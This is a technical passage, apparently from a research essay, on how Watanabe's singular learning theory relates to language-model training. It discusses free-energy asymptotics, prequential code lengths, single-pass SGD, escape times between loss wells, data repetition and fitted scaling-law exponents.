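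The n^(1/3) noise term described earlier comes from Watanabe's counterexample. The true distribution is a standard normal in the plane, centered at the origin. The model's distributions have the same shape, but their centers lie on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from the origin to this curve is 1 + a⁴, so the curve nearly follows the unit circle near a = 0. Moving from 0 to a small value of a therefore changes the model's predictions by a divergence of about a²/2 but raises the loss by only a⁴/2.

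Even a little sampling noise can therefore move the posterior far along the curve. The excess loss of a typical draw from the posterior falls as n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. With a trillion training samples, the noise lowers the free energy by about 5,000 nats, whereas λ log n is 7 nats.

Exact symmetries of a transformer do not violate the condition, because they leave its predictions unchanged. The condition fails only if there is a family of parameter settings that make different predictions but are almost equally good. A network might have such a family if it could gain accuracy on one topic by losing accuracy on another, with almost no change in its overall loss.

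A near violation also matters at finite n. If the loss in the example rose as Aa²/2, the problem would be renormalizable, but the noise would still lower the free energy by about 1/(2A) nats on average. For A = 0.001, this reduction is about 500 nats from a single parameter.

The gap also affects λ. The proofs that λ is small for oversized networks assume that some units aren't needed to represent the true distribution. If every extra unit slightly improves the prediction of text, the best setting uses all of them, and λ may be close to d/2 once we set aside exact symmetries. A low effective coefficient at realistic n would then come from improvements too small to detect with n samples.

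### Several equally good solutions

Relatively finite variance fails whenever two best parameter settings make different predictions, because the difference between their losses has zero mean but nonzero variance. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, illustrate this by fitting a single S-shaped curve to a function that rises, levels off and falls again. The curve can follow the rise or the fall but not both, and by symmetry the two choices have the same expected loss.

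On any actual sample, one of them fits better by luck. Their total losses differ by a random amount with standard deviation √(nV), where V is the variance of the difference between their log probabilities for one sample. The posterior goes to the luckier solution, so the average free energy gains a negative term:

E[Fₙ] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂−1) log log n + O(1)

For two solutions, μ = √(V/2π), and λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the solutions, weighted by how often each one fits the sample best. In simulations with 100 to 600 samples, the measured free energy differed from this formula by a roughly constant amount.

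The expected loss on the next sample is about L(w₀) − μ/(2√n), which is lower than either solution achieves alone. Occasionally the two solutions fit the training set about equally well, and the posterior average then mixes them and predicts better than either. This advantage disappears as n grows, so the expected loss rises with more data.

The local version of the formula still works, because it uses each region's own loss on the sample. But random variation in the sample can outweigh a difference in λ. Suppose two solutions of a language model have the same expected loss, and the difference between their log probabilities for a token has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Over 1.4 trillion independent tokens, this variation typically gives one of them an advantage of about 118,000 nats. A difference in λ would have to be about 4,200 to have as large an effect. Correlated errors within documents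 would raise both numbers.

Two solutions are unlikely to have exactly equal expected losses unless a symmetry forces them to. With these numbers, though, chance can determine which solution is favored when their expected losses differ by less than about 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

### The best attainable loss falls as models grow

For a fixed model, L(w₀) is a constant, so it cancels when we compare two equally good regions of the same network. Larger networks can predict text better, so L(w₀) falls toward the entropy of the text as the models get larger. The leading term nL(w₀) then depends on d as well as n.

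This can badly distort an estimate of λ. Suppose the best parameter setting of a 70-billion-parameter model has a loss 0.1 nats per token above the entropy, and this gap shrinks as d^(−0.3). Over 1.4 trillion tokens the gap adds 140 billion nats, more than the 107 billion that complexity contributed in the earlier regression of the same size. If we train larger and larger models at 20 tokens per parameter, we can subtract the entropy from their free energies and plot the result against log n. Assuming complexity contributes as much as it did in the regression, the slope at 70 billion parameters is about 205 billion, but the model's effective learning coefficient is only 33 billion.

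The gap accounts for 98 billion of that slope. The other 107 billion comes from complexity, which grows both because each step adds parameters and because it adds data. To subtract the gap, researchers have to estimate its size, usually by fitting a formula to measured losses. To isolate the effect of more data, they also have to keep the model fixed.

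## What changes when each token is seen once

Training on each piece of text only once does not violate any hypothesis of Watanabe's theorem. The posterior includes one likelihood factor per observation, no matter how many times the optimizer processes the text.

If a model reads a corpus four times, n is still the number of distinct tokens. Treating all four passes as fresh samples would raise every likelihood to the fourth power, and in a regular model this would make the posterior's standard deviation half what it should be.

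Training in a single pass changes how the theorem relates to the trained network. It makes the running training loss comparable to the free energy, but it also limits the optimizer to one update from each token.

### The free energy as a running total

Let Zₜ be the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the first t samples. Then Fₜ = −log Zₜ, and Z₀ = 1. Dividing one of these probabilities by the previous one gives

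Zₜ / Zₜ₋₁ = ∫ p(Xₜ|w) p(w|X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁) dw

where p(w|X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁) is the posterior after t − 1 samples. The right-hand side is the probability that the posterior average gives to the next sample. Multiplying these ratios together and taking minus the logarithm gives

Fₙ = −log p(X₁) − log p(X₂|X₁) − … − log p(Xₙ|X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior, lands heads three times. The predicted probabilities of heads before each toss are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and their product is 1/4. Averaging w³ over all biases w from 0 to 1 also gives 1/4.

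This identity holds for any data, including dependent tokens and changing mixtures. If the samples are also independent draws from one distribution q with entropy S, then

E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] = S + E[Gₙ]

where Gₙ is the learner's excess loss on a fresh sample. So the expected loss on the next sample is exactly the increase in the expected free energy. Nagayasu and Watanabe point out that this is true at every n, not only in the limit.

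Complexity can therefore add much more to the loss on average over a run than it does at the end. In the Chinchilla-sized regression, with 20 samples per parameter, complexity added an average of 0.076 nats per label, but the excess loss on the next label at the end of the run is about 0.023 nats.

### The area under the training curve

A one-pass training run produces a similar sum. The software computes each batch's loss with the current weights before updating them, so unless the corpus contains duplicates, those weights have not been trained on any of the batch's text. Multiplying each batch's loss by its token count and adding the results gives the area under the training curve, which equals minus the log of the probability that the training procedure gave to the whole corpus.

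It is also a code length, since standard compression methods can use such probabilities to encode the data in a message of almost exactly that length. (One nat is 1.44 bits.) This technique is called *prequential* ("predictive sequential") coding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits it to Philip Dawid, who developed it in 1984, and to Jorma Rissanen's work on minimum description length.

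Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the code as a message between two people who start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes each block of data with a network trained on the earlier blocks. The receiver decodes the block with an identical network, then trains that network on it to prepare for the next block. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained weights, although the sender never sent the weights separately.

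Using large batches lengthens the code only slightly. Each improvement in the loss takes effect at most one batch late, which lengthens the code by at most the largest batch size times the total fall in the loss. In DeepSeek's largest run, with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, a total fall of 10 nats would add at most 944 million nats, or 0.00003 nats per token.

### Splitting the area into model and data

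Two 2026 papers estimate how much of this code describes the model and how much describes the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimates the model's share as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* makes a similar split, but subtracts the final network's loss on its training data from the code length. Yang and colleagues call this second difference the *regret*.

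The two versions can give quite different answers, even for an ideal Bayesian learner. In the Chinchilla-sized regression, the complexity cost is 107 billion nats. The learner's excess loss at the end of training, multiplied by the 1.4 trillion labels, is 33 billion nats, so the area above the final loss is only 74 billion. But the learner's final estimate fits the labels it has already seen better than the true weights do, by 33 billion nats, so the regret measured against that estimate is 140 billion.

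When the curvatures decay as a power law, the area above the final loss can leave out an even larger share of the complexity term. In the earlier example with a = 2 and a million parameters, the complexity term was about 15,650 nats and λ(n) was 7,800. Subtracting the final loss removes λ(n), which leaves only about half of the complexity term.

It's also unclear in what sense either quantity describes the weights. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier argued informally that a prequential code contains a description of the trained model. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. But their proof requires a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, which a language model can't do because the same context often has several reasonable continuations. In their experiments on two image-classification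 datasets, the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes its split as heuristic and also offers a stricter method called *requential coding*. A student network learns from synthetic data generated by a teacher network, and the code length is the accumulated divergence between their predictions. This gives an explicit code for the student. The prequential estimates were typically larger than the requential ones, but the two methods often ranked datasets similarly.

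### Comparing the area with the Bayesian free energy

The total area avoids the problem of splitting, but it still isn't Fₙ, because the two are code lengths for the same text under different predictors. If the true parameters were drawn from the prior, no predictor could have a shorter expected code than the Bayesian one, so the area would on average be at least as large as Fₙ. But human writing didn't come from a network with weights drawn from a prior, so for real text either number could be smaller.

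Estimating a mean shows how large the difference can be in both directions. Suppose we observe two million numbers with variance 1, and the Bayesian learner has a standard normal prior for their mean. Gradient descent starts at zero and moves its estimate a fraction 0.001 of the way toward each new number. The table gives the expected excess loss in nats, relative to a predictor that knows the true mean.

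| True mean | Bayesian learner | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | about 7 | about 500 |
| 0 for the first million, then 1 | about 250,000 | about 750 |

Gradient descent does worse than the Bayesian learner when the mean stays fixed, because every new number disturbs its estimate. But it does much better after the mean jumps, because the Bayesian learner still gives old and new numbers equal weight. Pretraining mixtures also change, so a shorter code may only show that the optimizer adapted faster.

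The area under the training curve is still useful for comparing complete training procedures on the same stream of text. If one run's area is a billion nats lower than another's, its architecture, initialization and optimizer together gave the text e^(1,000,000,000) times the probability. The expected area also cannot fall below the entropy of the text. But the area depends on the whole run, from random weights to the last update. Most alignment uses of the formula compare the free energy of the region where training ended with that of another region, and a single training curve gives neither.

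### What one pass of gradient descent learns

On the first pass through shuffled data, each batch is independent of the current weights, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected loss L(w). One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is therefore noisy gradient descent on the expected loss. On later passes, the weights depend on the data, so the gradients lead toward the minimum of the training loss instead.

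It might seem that one-pass training is therefore better at minimizing L(w), but it can use the data less efficiently. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, compare the two for linear regression with a fixed number of parameters and curvature bounded away from zero. With noise of variance 1 and the best constant learning rate, the expected excess losses are approximately

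- one pass: [tr(H) / (8s_min)] × (log n)/n
- many passes: d/(2n)

Here H is the matrix of curvatures and s_min is the smallest curvature. The result for many passes is λ/n, the same as for the Bayesian learner. If all the curvatures are equal, one pass is worse by a factor of (log n)/4, which is about 7 at 1.4 trillion samples. Unequal curvatures increase this factor.

The logarithm comes from the constant learning rate. If the learning rate eventually falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, the error after one pass exceeds λ/n by at most a factor proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. This bound is weak when the ratio is huge, as in the example with a = 2 and a million parameters, where the ratio is 10¹².

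For that example we can directly calculate the expected excess loss of SGD at a constant learning rate. With 100 million samples and one sample per step, the best rate is about 0.001 and the excess loss is 0.0014 nats, compared with 0.00008 for the Bayesian learner. Multiplying the SGD excess loss by n to estimate λ(n) would give 140,000 instead of 7,800.

The distribution of weights under SGD also differs from the posterior. In the sharpest direction, the posterior variance is about 10⁻⁸, whereas SGD keeps fluctuating with a variance of about 0.0005. In the thousandth direction, the data have reduced the posterior variance to 0.01, but SGD has covered only about a tenth of the distance to the correct value. The posterior's width depends on n, while the SGD distribution's width depends on the learning rate and batch size. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise but also slows movement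 along flat directions.

Language-model optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which reduces this problem when the sharp and flat directions line up with individual weights. Levine also notes that Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to one Bayesian update rule. This derivation does not guarantee that a network will visit the regions where most of the posterior lies, because gradient descent evaluates only the settings along its path, while Bayesian updating reweights every region of parameter space at once.

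### Opposing staircases

Levine proposes testing the connection between the two kinds of learning in deep linear networks, where both are unusually well understood. A two-layer linear network learns a matrix whose strength in different directions is given by its singular values. For suitable initial weights, the learned strength a of a direction with singular value s follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

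where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 10⁻⁶, a direction with s = 1 reaches half its final strength at time 6.9τ, and one with s = 0.5 at 13.1τ. When the singular values are well separated, the loss falls in a staircase, with a long plateau before each new direction is learned. Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

SGD noise seems to leave this picture largely unchanged. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derive a separate equation for each direction, assuming the weights are aligned and balanced. The noise along a direction peaks before the network has fully learned that direction. In experiments, they found qualitatively the same behavior without those assumptions.

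Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" is whether some version of the learning coefficient λ rises as the loss falls. There is good reason to expect this. For a linear network with two 4×4 layers, the known formula gives λ = 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8 for true matrices of rank 0 to 4, and a network that has learned only the first k directions resembles one whose true matrix has rank k.

But the network is at a saddle of the full loss, where the usual definition of λ fails. Some nearby parameter settings have lower loss, so the volume of settings with loss at most ε above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero with ε. As one possible replacement, Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and measuring how fast their volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

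This candidate definition cannot produce the staircase. Near a saddle, a surface of dimension d − 1 separates higher losses from lower ones. The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's include a layer around that surface, with a volume of at least order ε. The exponent is therefore at most 1 at every saddle, while λ at the final minimum of the 4×4 network is 8. An exponent that climbs gradually would need a different definition, perhaps one that ignores the directions the network has not started to learn. Levine also suggests running the sampling estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase as a first check.

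If the estimated complexity does rise during single-epoch training, the cause could be more tokens or more updates, because the two increase together. The loss staircase appears even in gradient descent on the expected loss, which has no sample size, so it can occur without a growing dataset. Changing the batch size or repeating data would help separate the effects of tokens and updates.

### How long a network stays in one region

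A network that has settled in one low-loss region might later move to another with a larger share of the posterior. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes on average under a simplified form of noisy training. Their motivation is AI safety, since if the two regions correspond to different learned behaviors, the transition time indicates how long the first behavior would persist under further training.

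They study Langevin diffusion, in which the weights move downhill on the loss while receiving random noise of equal strength in every direction. The temperature ε measures the strength of the noise. There are two separate regions, or wells, with the same minimum loss, and any path between them has to climb at least to a height h above it. As ε goes to zero, the mean time to leave a well with learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m, and reach the other, is approximately

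C ε^(λ − d/2) (log 1/ε)^(m−1) e^(h/ε)

where C depends on the well and the saddle but not on ε. The time is proportional to the probability mass in the starting well divided by a measure of how easily the diffusion crosses the saddle. The mass shrinks as ε^λ, apart from logarithms, and the ease of crossing as ε^(d/2) e^(−h/ε). With the same barrier, a smaller λ means a longer stay.

This is consistent with the posterior giving more mass to wells with smaller λ. For two wells joined by one saddle, the mean times to leave the wells are in the same ratio as their probability masses. At ε = 10⁻⁶, reducing a well's λ by 1 multiplies the mean time to leave it by a million, apart from constant factors. Raising the barrier by just 0.000014 nats would have the same effect, so modest differences in barrier height can outweigh differences in λ.

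The formula also suggests that such a process would not reach the posterior within a training run. Langevin diffusion settles into the posterior if ε = 1/n and the prior is flat. With 1.4 trillion samples and a barrier of 0.001 nats per sample, the exponential factor in the crossing time is e^(1,400,000,000). SGD noise is usually much stronger, so real crossings could be much faster, but then the long-run distribution would not be the posterior.

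Wang and Zhu's theorem also holds d fixed, which causes the same problem as in the free-energy formula. Suppose d/2 − λ is a billion, a small gap for a model with 70 billion parameters. With a barrier of 0.001 nats, the exponential factor outweighs the power of ε only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At higher temperatures, the power of ε dominates and the formula is not guaranteed to be accurate.

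Other assumptions are just as far from pretraining. Wang and Zhu assume that the weights are periodic, like angles, that the loss is analytic, and that every lowest path goes through one saddle with no flat directions. They leave the uneven, state-dependent noise of SGD to future work. They also caution that a mean transition time does not give the probability of a transition during a run of fixed length, and that two separate wells may represent the same function.

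### How much training is still single-epoch

DeepSeek's 2026 training runs closely fit the single-pass description. Other developers may find single-pass training harder to sustain. Yan and colleagues cite a projection that public text could run out as early as 2028. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier training has already exhausted high-quality public text, forcing developers to use multiple epochs.

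In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs on the same data was nearly as good as training on fresh data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for one to sixteen epochs, then used one-epoch runs to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens.

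A repeated token teaches a Bayesian learner nothing if the learner recognizes it as a copy, because the posterior already contains all the token's information. The measured value of repeated tokens therefore shows how much a single pass leaves unlearned. This amount was especially large in long runs. With a total of 300 training tokens per parameter and eight epochs, a repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a new one on average, so eight passes over a corpus were as good as one pass over 5.6 times as much text. These results show that one-pass training can fall far short of what the same text and architecture allow, though they don't measure how well the full posterior would predict.

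The value of repetition eventually declines. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, where the token count includes repeats. The measured thresholds were about four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in language models trained on up to 200 billion tokens including repeats: the number of epochs at which the benefit levels off grew in proportion to the log of the dataset size.

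Larger models tolerate fewer epochs if the amount of distinct text stays the same. On one billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at 3.6 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on general web text stayed near four. Weight decay reduces the harm from repetition, and they trained without it. Their models were also small, so these thresholds may not carry over to frontier models.

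Training for too many epochs can raise a network's held-out loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the 100 epochs. Replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones delayed the minimum to epoch 28 and lowered it to 3.841. Further passes over the same data would not change the posterior, so the rise came from the optimizer.

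The arrangement of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept the share of repeated text at 10 percent and varied how often each document appeared. For a 344-million-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, around 100 repeats did the most harm, giving the same loss as a run without repeats that used 67 percent of the compute. Repeating more documents fewer times, or fewer documents more often, did less harm.

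When the training curve is used as a code length, only losses from the first epoch belong in the total, because in later epochs the network has already learned from each batch before its loss is measured. Accidental duplicates within the first epoch don't invalidate the code, but they lower the running loss by an amount that won't carry over to fresh text.

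## What measured learning curves say

Single-pass training runs directly test Watanabe's formula. For a model of fixed size and a large enough number of training tokens n, the excess loss should be about λ/n, so doubling the data should halve it. In curves fitted to real language models, doubling the data removes only about a fifth of the excess.

### Fitted scaling laws

Researchers summarize many training runs with a scaling law, a formula for the final loss in terms of d and n. The most common one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind Chinchilla and the 20-token recipe:

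L(d, n) = E + A/d^α + B/n^β

E estimates the entropy of text, and A/d^α is the gap between that entropy and the best loss a model with d parameters can reach. The *data term*, B/n^β, is the extra loss from training on only n tokens. For a fixed model, the first two terms are constant, so the data term corresponds to λ/n, and the theorem would require β = 1.

The 2022 paper reported β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of its runs from the positions and colors of points in a published figure. After dropping five outliers, they obtained β = 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. They traced the difference to the original fitting program, which had stopped too early, and to the paper's rounding of β down from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

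Other fits give similar exponents. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), assumed that α and β were equal and found 0.353 on the C4 web corpus. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the data exponent is always 1/3, and its unconstrained fit to the recovered Chinchilla runs gives 0.34. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, in *Skaling* (2026), fitted the formula to two large sets of runs and found 0.24 for the published Farseer set and 0.31 for their own.

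*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) came closest to the theorem's setting by fitting a separate curve to each model size. The exponents for the Chinchilla runs ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The exponent for the paper's own two-layer transformers was about 0.51.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited learning

An exponent below 1 does not contradict the theorem if n is still too small for the asymptotic result to apply. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer et al., 2021) distinguishes two regimes.

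In the *variance-limited* regime, one resource grows while the other stays fixed and becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a model of fixed size trains on a growing amount n of data. Its training loss approaches the expected loss, with a variance proportional to 1/n. If the trained network depends smoothly on the training loss, its average test loss approaches a limit and differs from it by an amount proportional to 1/n. The exponent is therefore 1 for any architecture and any data. Bahri and colleagues observed this exponent in deep networks on standard datasets. They did not prove it for small-batch training, but they expect it to hold there if settings such as the batch size stay fixed as the data grow.

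In the *resolution-limited* regime, the resource being increased is the one that limits performance, as when a very large model trains on limited data. More data then let the model capture finer detail. If the data lie on a smooth surface with D dimensions, halving the distance between neighboring examples takes 2^D times as many examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/D. Linear models behave similarly when the strengths of their features fall off as a power law.

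Watanabe's theorem belongs to the variance-limited regime, because it fixes the model and takes n to infinity. It also gives the constant, λ, for a Bayesian learner. Chinchilla's exponent is typical of the resolution-limited regime even though it had 20 tokens per parameter, so having more tokens than parameters is evidently not enough to put a model in the variance-limited regime.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links. A learner that counted how often each step occurred would have an excess loss proportional to 1/n, which is an exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent averaged 0.75. On sequences generated from a table of English word-pair frequencies, which counting could also learn at a rate of 1/n, it averaged 0.55. So transformers trained in one pass can have an exponent below 1 even when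 the task amounts to estimating a finite table of probabilities.

### The λ implied by the data term

None of these papers calculates a learning coefficient, but their constants are enough to calculate one. If the data term were λ/n, multiplying it by n would give λ.

λ can be at most d/2, which at 20 tokens per parameter limits the excess loss to 0.025 nats per token. The fitted data terms for Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, are all larger. The constants published in 2022, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, give 0.16 nats, so λ would be 3.3d. With the unrounded β, the data term is 0.14 nats and λ would be 2.8d. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with B = 2,085, gives 0.075 nats and 1.5d.

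The table repeats the calculation for other fits, including one from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024). Those fits used different text and smaller models, so applying them to a 70-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

| Runs behind the fit | β | Data term (nats per token) | λ from the data term | λ from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants, unrounded | 0.285 | 0.14 | 2.8d | 0.62d |
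| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.366 | 0.075 | 1.5d | 0.43d |
| C4 web text | 0.353 | 0.077 | 1.5d | 0.43d |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.24 | 0.17 | 3.4d | 0.61d |
| Farseer | 0.24 | 0.13 | 2.7d | 0.48d |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs | 0.31 | 0.12 | 2.4d | 0.58d |

All the values in the fourth column are far above d/2, but they depend on the loss the model would reach with unlimited data, which can only be estimated by extrapolating the curve. The last column avoids this problem by comparing a model trained on n tokens with the same model trained on n/2. If the excess is λ/n, the second half of the data lowers the loss by 2λ/n − λ/n = λ/n, whatever the limiting loss is. The λ calculated this way is between 0.43d and 0.62d, close to the ceiling of d/2. So at 20 tokens per parameter, there is only weak evidence that the data term is too large for a Bayesian learner near its limit.

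The evidence from longer runs is much stronger. Sardana and colleagues trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters on up to 500 tokens per parameter. According to their fit, the last doubling of the data lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats. Under Watanabe's asymptotics, with λ at most d/2, that doubling could have lowered the loss by only 0.001 nats.

The implied λ also grows without limit as n increases, because n × B/n^β is proportional to n^(1−β). With the refitted constants, the value from the whole data term passes d/2 at about 3.5 tokens per parameter. Multiplying this λ by log n would also give a poor estimate of the free energy. At Chinchilla's size, 1.5d × log n is 42 nats per parameter, whereas summing the data term over all run lengths from zero to n gives about 2.4.

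### Other sources of excess loss

One reason the constant can be large is that developers keep a single setting of the weights, whose expected error can be much larger than the posterior average's error of λ/n. This could explain an implied coefficient of 1.5d at one value of n, but not an exponent of 0.37.

A more likely explanation for both is that the optimizer doesn't learn everything it could from the data. If gradient descent misses a direction that the data determine well, the loss from that direction stays roughly constant as n grows. Its contribution to n times the excess loss then grows without bound, whereas for a Bayesian learner it is at most about ½.

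Experiments with repeated text suggest how large this effect is. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggest that four passes over the same text are as good as one pass over four times as much fresh text. If that held for Chinchilla, four passes over its text would lower its data term from 0.075 to about 0.045 nats without adding any information. At least 40 percent of the term would then reflect incomplete learning, and the rest would still imply a λ of 0.9d.

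Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, compared AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, with three other optimizers. For most run lengths, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as the Muon optimizer to reach the same loss. Muon's advantage was roughly constant, so it did not change the exponent of the scaling law. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) likewise states that most improvements to models and optimizers leave the exponent unchanged.

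ADANA, an optimizer that averages gradients over increasingly long periods during training, was an exception. To match ADANA's loss, AdamW needed a token count that grew as ADANA's token count raised to a power between 1.15 and 1.20. If both approach the same limiting loss and AdamW's exponent is 0.37, ADANA's is about 0.43. An exponent that changes with the optimizer cannot be a property of the model and data alone, unlike the exponent of a Bayesian learner, which has no optimizer.

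The starting point also affects the exponent. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) trained models in two stages. In the second stage, they either switched the data to code or mathematics or enlarged the network. Across more than 450 runs, the exponent for second-stage tokens fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of first-stage tokens. By contrast, in Watanabe's theorem, a different smooth, positive prior changes the constant in the free energy but not λ or the exponent of 1.

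Some of the evidence points to the text rather than the optimizer. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text in more than 110 runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period, and leveled off again. The times of these drops followed a power law, and the team could use them to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. Runs with different random seeds learned the same tokens at similar times. This suggests that the structure of the text largely sets the order of learning, as one would expect if finer details become detectable as n grows. But it doesn't show whether a Bayesian learner would have needed as much data to learn the same tokens.

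Training schedules can distort the curves as well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that a long warmup and large batches both raised the measured loss. During warmup, the learning rate rises from near zero. A warmup of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so it can change the fitted exponent. Everett and Qiu found that linear learning-rate decay worked best at 20 tokens per parameter, while cosine decay worked best at 160 and 640.

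### How the form of the fit affects β

The exponent and the limiting loss are hard to estimate separately. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that fitting a power law without a limiting loss can reduce the exponent to less than half its proper value. The usual formula includes a limiting loss but assumes that the effects of model size and data add. Barkeshli and colleagues instead fitted each model size separately, which cut the squared error on the Chinchilla runs to about a sixth.

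An earlier scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, published in 2020, made a different assumption. It combined the two effects as

L = [(N_c/d)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/n]^(α_D)

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants. If d is fixed and n is very large, the excess loss in this formula is proportional to 1/n. Kaplan and colleagues chose the form partly for that reason, so its exponent of 1 at fixed d is an assumption and not a measurement.

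Videau and colleagues let the runs determine this exponent. Their formula is

L = E + (A/d^α + B/n^β)^k

The formula reduces to the usual law if k = 1. Across the fits, k was between 0.31 and 0.45 and β between 0.33 and 0.63, so the exponent changes during training. It is kβ, or 0.15 to 0.20, while data are the main bottleneck, but for a fixed model it rises toward β as n grows. The exponent therefore moves in the direction the theorem requires but stops well short of 1.

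The formula predicted held-out runs with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter with an average error of 0.4 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the additive law. However, a change in k can be partly offset by a change in E. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the fitted E was 1.75 with the additive law and 1.14 with the new formula. No run was long enough to show where the loss levels off, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss would eventually disappear. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was about 0.8 to 0.9, and the new formula was no more accurate than the additive law.

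*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the data term and the model term can barely be separated using runs trained at a single ratio of tokens to parameters. If n = 20d and α = β, the two terms combine into a single constant times d^(−α), and any split between them fits equally well. Of the 24 published sets of runs the paper examines, 13 cover too narrow a range of ratios to separate the terms well. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, cover a wide enough range. For a series trained only at the compute-optimal ratio, the λ calculated from the data term would be almost arbitrary.

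### Training far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

The most direct test is to keep d fixed and add more data. Developers do this because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They plotted the loss above E against training compute, with a separate line for each ratio of tokens to parameters. The lines were nearly parallel, so the exponent hardly changed as the ratio increased. Their scaling law, fitted to much smaller runs, also predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

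This result describes the joint limit, because each line follows models that grow along with their data. It is often taken to mean that over-training leaves the exponent unchanged, but the exponent for a model of fixed size could approach 1 without making the lines visibly less parallel. At high token-to-parameter ratios, most of the remaining loss comes from the model term. Gadre and colleagues also tuned their training settings only at 20 tokens per parameter.

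Sardana and colleagues went further, with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and used no text twice. The loss was still falling at the end of the longest runs. They then refitted the usual law as they included longer and longer runs:

| Runs included | β | E |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.13 | 0.17 |
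| Up to 250 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| All, up to 10,000 | 0.24 | 1.45 |

The fitted exponent nearly doubled, and the limiting loss E rose by 1.28 nats. A higher limiting loss makes the fitted exponent larger even if the curve itself changes little. A curve that was starting to level off would also produce a larger exponent, and Sardana and colleagues found that laws fitted to shorter runs overestimated the benefit of more data. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, so the usual formula may be wrong for those runs.

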